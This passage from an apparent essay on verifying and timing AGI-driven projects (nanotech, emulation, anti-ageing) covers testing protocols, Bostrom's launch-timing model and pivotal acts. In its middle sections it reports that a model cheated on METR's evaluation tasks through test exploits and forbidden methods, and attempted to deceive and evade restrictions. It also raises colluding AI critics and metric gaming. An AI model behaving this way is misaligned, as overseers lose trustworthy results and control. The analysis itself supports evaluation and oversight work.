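2. Divide the project into stages whose products someone can test separately. For a nanofactory these might be a tool with a measured success rate, then a tool that reloads, then two blocks joined together. Release the equipment for each stage only after the previous one has passed.
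3. Ask for predictions before each test, including the conditions under which the product should fail. A correct prediction of a failure is good evidence that the designer understands the product.
4. Fix the design, then let other people choose tests that the designer has not seen.
5. Have a second laboratory repeat the result from written instructions, with its own materials.
6. Reward the checkers for finding faults, and make sure that the developer can neither choose them nor edit their report.

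If a faulty design has a 10% chance of failing each unseen test, 20 tests have an 88% chance of exposing it, and 44 tests have a 99% chance. This assumes that the tests cover different conditions, since 44 tests at room temperature won't reveal that a part breaks when it is hot.

AI systems can do much of this work, and Drexler expects them to be especially useful as critics of one another's proposals. But relying on them alone would be unwise, because it is disputed whether AI systems would collude. A physical test by a second laboratory helps because its outcome depends on how the product behaves, not on what the critics say.

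### How long each goal takes to check

The goals differ enormously in how soon an outsider could know whether the AI had succeeded:

| Result | First useful check | Time needed | What could stay unknown for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | A computer checks every step | Hours | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| Carbon pair placed on silicon | A new microscope image | Within a day | Whether it would hold in a larger structure |
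| New protein | Make it and measure what it does | Weeks | What it does in the body |
| Brain-computer interface | Speed and errors in daily use | Weeks | Whether the implant lasts ten years |
| Preserved brain | Electron microscopy of samples | Weeks | Whether anyone could recover the memories |
| Drug for one disease | Trial against a placebo | About a year | Rare or late side effects |
| Emulation of a person | Questions about the person's past | Days | Whether the personality stays the same over years |
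| Drug that slows ageing | Illnesses and deaths in a large trial | Six years or more | The effect on maximum lifespan |
| Embryo with hundreds of edits | Adult health and intelligence | Two decades | Effects on the next generation |

An AGI could make slow trials a bigger problem by producing designs faster than anyone can test them. If it proposed 20 anti-ageing drugs a year, it would have proposed 120 before the first six-year trial ended, and all of them might depend on the same mistaken idea. A sensible client would spread the early trials across different theories of ageing, even if the AGI were confident about one of them.

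Memory is the easiest part of an emulation to check. Before the scan, the person could write down a few hundred private memories and leave them sealed with a trustee, who would later question the emulation about them. The AI that built the emulation must never see the list, because it could then supply the answers itself.

Personality is much harder to check, because small errors can add up without showing in any single neuron. Suppose every simulated neuron is wrong by 1%. If the errors point in random directions, they average out to a few millionths of a per cent across 86 billion neurons. If every neuron releases 1% too much of the same chemical, the average error stays at 1%. A test of individual neurons with a tolerance of 2% would pass both brains, although the second might have a noticeably different personality. Testers therefore have to compare whole systems over time, first in animals.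 They would have no living original to compare a human emulation with, only records and the opinions of people who knew the person.

### How failure shows

An AI that relies on a simulator can easily go wrong without anyone noticing, because it can try so many designs. Suppose it tests a million designs for a molecular tool, of which 1,000 would work. If the simulator passes 95% of the working designs and 1% of the others, it passes 950 good designs and 9,990 bad ones, so fewer than one in ten of the designs that pass will work. Choosing the designs with the highest scores can make this worse, since some score well because of errors in the simulator.

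A laboratory test with the same error rates would raise the share of working designs to about 90%, if its errors were independent of the simulator's. A second simulator built on the same approximations might barely raise the share at all. A typical sign of this kind of failure is a design that performs far better than similar ones in simulation but loses that advantage when someone builds it or changes the method of calculation.

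In other cases the AI meets the stated measure but not the aim behind it. For example, it might design a drug that lowers the reading on an ageing clock without keeping anyone healthier. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Drexler's ideas, reports the worry that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks on a website, than vague ones, such as giving readers something of value. Transhumanist goals involve many vague criteria, such as "healthy" and "the same person". These need measurable substitutes, and a client should use several that would be hard to satisfy all at once without achieving the real aim.

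This problem already affects measurements of current models' abilities. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR (2026) found that the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours when those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

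The rate of cheating was the highest METR had detected in any public model it had tested the same way, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Someone who commissions an engineering project should decide how to score the results before seeing them. Counting a forbidden shortcut as a failure makes sense in such a project, because a design that passes only by exploiting the test is useless in a factory.

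METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported bad behaviour in its own use of the model. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR says, it might be behaving better, or its misbehaviour might be harder to detect. The evaluation also had limited independence. OpenAI had to approve the published account because METR had seen confidential information. METR says the approval did not change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

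An AI can also exceed its authority while completing its task. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to deceive or get around restrictions. They are reason to expect the problem in capable systems, but we can't tell from them how often an AGI running a laboratory would do the same.

In a laboratory, the authorised scope includes the machines the AI may run, the materials it may order and the organisms it may alter. A modified virus or self-copying machine is hard to recall once it has left the building, whereas a programmer can usually restore a file from a backup. The client should therefore treat a stage as failed if the AI went beyond the authorised scope, even if the product is excellent.

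## Whether to set the task, and when to start

People have to make some decisions about these goals before AGI exists. A charity that wants to slow ageing can spend its money now or save it until AGI arrives, and a government can try to speed up AI development or slow it down.

### Work now or wait for AGI

Suppose a project needs 20 years of work at today's speed, and an AGI arrives in year 8 and makes the work ten times faster. A team that waits for the AGI does all the work in two years and finishes in year 10. A team that starts now has 12 years of work left when the AGI arrives, does it in 1.2 years and finishes in year 9.2. Its first eight years of work bring the result forward by less than ten months.

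The answer changes if 5 of the 20 years are elapsed time that nobody can shorten, such as waiting to see whether treated people fall ill. If the team can do the two parts in either order, it has three options:

| Plan | Left to do when AGI arrives | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for AGI | 15 years of ordinary work and the 5 slow years | Year 14.5 |
| Start now with the ordinary work | 7 years of ordinary work and the 5 slow years | Year 13.7 |
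| Start now with the slow part | 12 years of ordinary work | Year 9.2 |

If AGI will make a step k times faster, each year spent on it beforehand brings the finish forward by 1/k of a year. In this example, a year spent on ordinary work saves about five weeks, while a year spent on the slow part saves a full year. So the slow steps that even AGI cannot shorten should come first.

Early work may turn out to be useless. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AGI finds a flaw in the early trial and has to repeat it, so that the team finishes in year 14.2. The team would still finish in year 12.7 on average, nearly two years sooner than if it had waited.

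AGI may also come late. If it arrives in year 30, a team that starts the first project now will finish in year 20, while a team that waits will finish in year 32. Waiting therefore delays completion by ten months if AGI arrives on time and by 12 years if it arrives in year 30. Someone confident about the date can reasonably postpone the thinking and spend the money on something else, but few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

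For ageing, the rule favours starting long human trials now and storing blood from the participants. It also favours improving brain preservation, which can't wait for AGI. Detailed designs for nanomachines are a much lower priority, because an AGI could probably produce them quickly.

Brain emulation is a harder test of the rule. It involves a lot of slow laboratory work, yet *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that early funding would speed it up very little. If AGI is ten years away, the memo's guess is that everything the field does before then, at a cost of about $600 million, will bring emulation forward by two months. A single $100 million investment would contribute about nine days of that.

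The memo gives several reasons to wait. The slow steps in its schedule take months, not years. The main obstacle is finding the rules by which synapses change, which probably requires abilities close to AGI. Other work, such as building microscopes, can go on at the same time, so finishing it early wouldn't make the project end sooner. A mouse connectome made today might also leave out a protein that later proves essential.

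These reasons narrow the rule without contradicting it. An early start helps most when a step takes years, people already know how to do it, and the rest of the project has to wait for it. A long trial of an ageing treatment meets these conditions much better than most work on emulation. The memo's figures are rough guesses, though, and its schedule has no year-long test of learning in mice, so it may undervalue some early animal research.

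### Hurrying AGI to save people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If AGI would soon cure ageing, delaying it by a year could mean tens of millions more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turns this argument into a model that counts only the interests of people already alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

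His simplest version compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

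This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, because a real decision-maker could also wait while researchers made the system safer.

His next version includes that option. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. His formula for the best date implies that the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to

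(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, which he sets at 2.5%, and m₁ is the risk afterwards, about 0.07%. The rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once the risk is below |
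|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

In the top row, starting is better than waiting even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because another year of such slow safety work would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die during the year.

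But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas about 170,000 people now die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the limit in the second row falls from 19% to about 6%. The limit would rise again during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older. The case for haste is therefore weaker than the table suggests, even for someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values.

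Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. His advice for that version, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then, in many cases, pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

Bostrom argues that if an effective treatment for ageing appeared without superintelligence, people could accept a much longer wait for safe superintelligence. He estimates that if everyone became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Starting slow research on ageing early is therefore useful even to someone who wants AGI delayed.

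### Replies to the argument for haste

Some critics accept the form of the argument but not the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is that high and there is no real progress on safety. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the system would be and how fast researchers could make it safer.

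Others object that the model leaves out future generations. Suppose the future could hold a hundred times as many people as are alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save, on average, as many lives as there are people on Earth now. That is about 130 times the number who die each year, so even a very long delay could be worthwhile, as Bostrom argued in 2003. This conclusion depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today, which many philosophers reject.

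Consent is a separate problem. A heart patient decides whether to have her own operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Averaging their interests doesn't give anyone permission to take the risk. Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decisions about risks to the whole world should ideally involve people in other countries and the public as well as the legislature.

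The decision-makers' interests may also differ from most people's. Binder's earlier paper on timing, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An elderly head of an AI company might therefore favour a launch date that most of the world would reject.

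Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as arguing for faster AI development and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would quote the paper to support acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex moral view. A proposer who cites the paper as a reason to hurry would therefore have to defend a position on the moral considerations that Bostrom left out.

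Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, with no fixed end date. Bostrom finds a short pause by the leading company more attractive, but it could last only until a rival caught up, and he estimates the current lead at a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

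A badly designed pause could still do harm. Bostrom warns that exempting national security would push the work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

### Which technology should come first

In the early 2000s, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. A vaccine saves far more people if it is ready before the epidemic than if it comes a year later.

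Advanced nanotechnology is hard to place in that order. Cheap machines that could make almost anything might let small groups build terrible weapons. They might also let governments replace nuclear weapons with ones less likely to destroy civilisation. They would probably make computers cheaper, which could bring AGI sooner.

That uncertainty is a reason not to hurry. Suppose nanotechnology is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Building it straight away has an expected value of zero. If people could first find out which was true, and build it only if it was good, the expected value would be 50. Waiting also keeps more options open, because people who wait can speed up later, whereas visible progress attracts money and researchers, which is hard to reverse.

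The example assumes that people will use the extra time to learn something and would stop if the news were bad. Very few people work on the question. At human speed, there would probably be years of obvious progress before a nanofactory appeared, which would give governments time to prepare. An AGI might shorten that warning considerably. Since governments take years to negotiate agreements, it would be good to start working out how to regulate nanofactories before AGI.

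Supporters of early emulation hope it would provide a safer kind of machine intelligence, because they expect software copied from a human brain to start with human values. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies, held a workshop in 2023 on whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to lower the risk from AGI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* replies that researchers would produce many partial emulations before a complete one, and that AI developers would use any that worked well to build more powerful systems. Carboncopies recommends work on emulation partly because AGI may need insights from the human brain. If so, emulation research would also bring AGI closer, which strengthens the worry.

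A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thinks the paper's objection is too general, because some projects to map the brain's wiring could make AI safer. That seems right. A wiring map of the regions that produce motivation might help explain where human values come from without making AI more capable. But a study of how the brain learns so quickly from little data could instead make AI more capable.

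According to the emulation memo, neither the benefit nor the harm is likely to be large. The memo estimates that a $100 million investment would bring AGI forward by about a day. It also gives reasons to doubt that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Small chemical changes can alter a person's character, and nobody knows how someone would behave in such strange circumstances.

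According to the memo, emulation could make AI safer only if the world halted AI development long enough for someone to finish an emulation. If early funding shortened a 12-month project by 0.3 months, it would matter only if the halt collapsed in the roughly nine days between the earlier and later finish dates. The chance of that is less than 1% even under the most favourable assumptions. But this calculation assumes that the project takes a year. If the halt came before AGI was available to help, emulation would take decades, and early work would matter much more.

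### Using one task to end the danger

Some writers have proposed using the first AGI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, a task they call a pivotal act. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a possible route to a good outcome in which developers build a "minimal aligned AGI". Such a system reliably does what its operators intend and has only the abilities needed to end the period of greatest risk.

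*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects two misreadings of that text. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan to build the system itself. And "minimal" referred to the system's abilities, not to the effort spent on safety. Every extra ability gives developers something else to make safe, so they should leave out any that the task doesn't need. The system should also fail safely if it turns out to be much smarter than they expected.

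The 2017 text did not say which technology the AGI would develop. Readers guessed brain emulation or enhanced intelligence, and others have suggested nanotechnology. Critics question whether anyone should plan such an act. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), considers plans to shut down every rival project by force, for example by destroying competitors' data or sending tiny robots to sabotage their equipment. He argues that the case for this is flawed and that such a plan harms the institution that holds it. A laboratory that intends to sabotage its rivals gives them a good reason to hide their work, hurry, and perhaps strike first.

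A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* doubts that a limited system could stop every country from building AGI. The system would have to be able to defeat all their armed forces, and its owners might then have to govern the world to prevent chaos. An AI that could do all this safely might be about as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything, which would remove the main advantage of choosing a single task.

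Time is another difficulty. If rivals are only months behind, a pivotal act has to succeed within months. A working nanofactory would probably take years even with AGI, and a human emulation more than a year, so neither could serve as a pivotal act unless something else held the rivals back first.

Defenders reply that several governments could agree on a pivotal act, so it needn't be one company's secret attack. An AGI might give those governments better ways to detect forbidden data centres or enforce a treaty. This answers much of Critch's objection, but it makes the plan depend on an international agreement, which a pivotal act was partly meant to make unnecessary.

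MIRI eventually gave priority to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. In late 2020 Soares wrote that the research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) reported that it was putting more effort into policy and public communication to achieve this agreement. It had lost hope that researchers would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought the chance of success was low.

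MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. In the meantime, Soares has suggested working on brain emulation or human enhancement. He and Yudkowsky would rather leave the problem of controlling AI to people more intelligent than anyone now alive. Waiting for such people would require a very long halt to AI development, because embryos chosen or edited today would take about two decades to become adults, and longer to become experienced scientists.

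A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. By his count, only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to the problem, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is beyond present human ability.

### Who gives the orders and who benefits

Even if an AGI is perfectly obedient, its ability to develop a nanofactory may give its operators weapons that no government can match, whatever task they first announced. The people who enforce a halt could also gain great power. A critic commenting on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* objects that the outcome would depend on the enforcers being almost purely altruistic. The post's author replies that regulation will be necessary even if some developers learn to build safe AGI, because others may build unsafe AGI.

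MIRI's idea of an adequate AGI project included a commitment to the common good and a "trustworthy command", in which managers understood the danger and would not object if the technical leaders had to abandon the project. These requirements are reasonable, but the people running a project can't be the judges of their own trustworthiness. Saunders points to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from most of Congress. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but thinks hiding such a project from the legislature would require an extremely strong justification.

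The goals also differ in how easily their benefits could spread. Other companies can copy a pill cheaply once its patent expires, so a drug that slowed ageing could eventually reach most people. At $40,000 an hour, emulation would at first be available only to the very rich or to people a government chose. A nanofactory could in principle make copies of itself for everyone, but its owners would have a strong reason to prevent this and could use concern about weapons as a credible excuse.

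The best time to settle these questions is before the work begins, when nobody yet knows who will control the result. An agreement could set out who owns the designs and who may use the machines, and it could give the power to stop the project to people who don't stand to profit from it. Once one group has a working nanofactory, it will have much less reason to agree to any of this.
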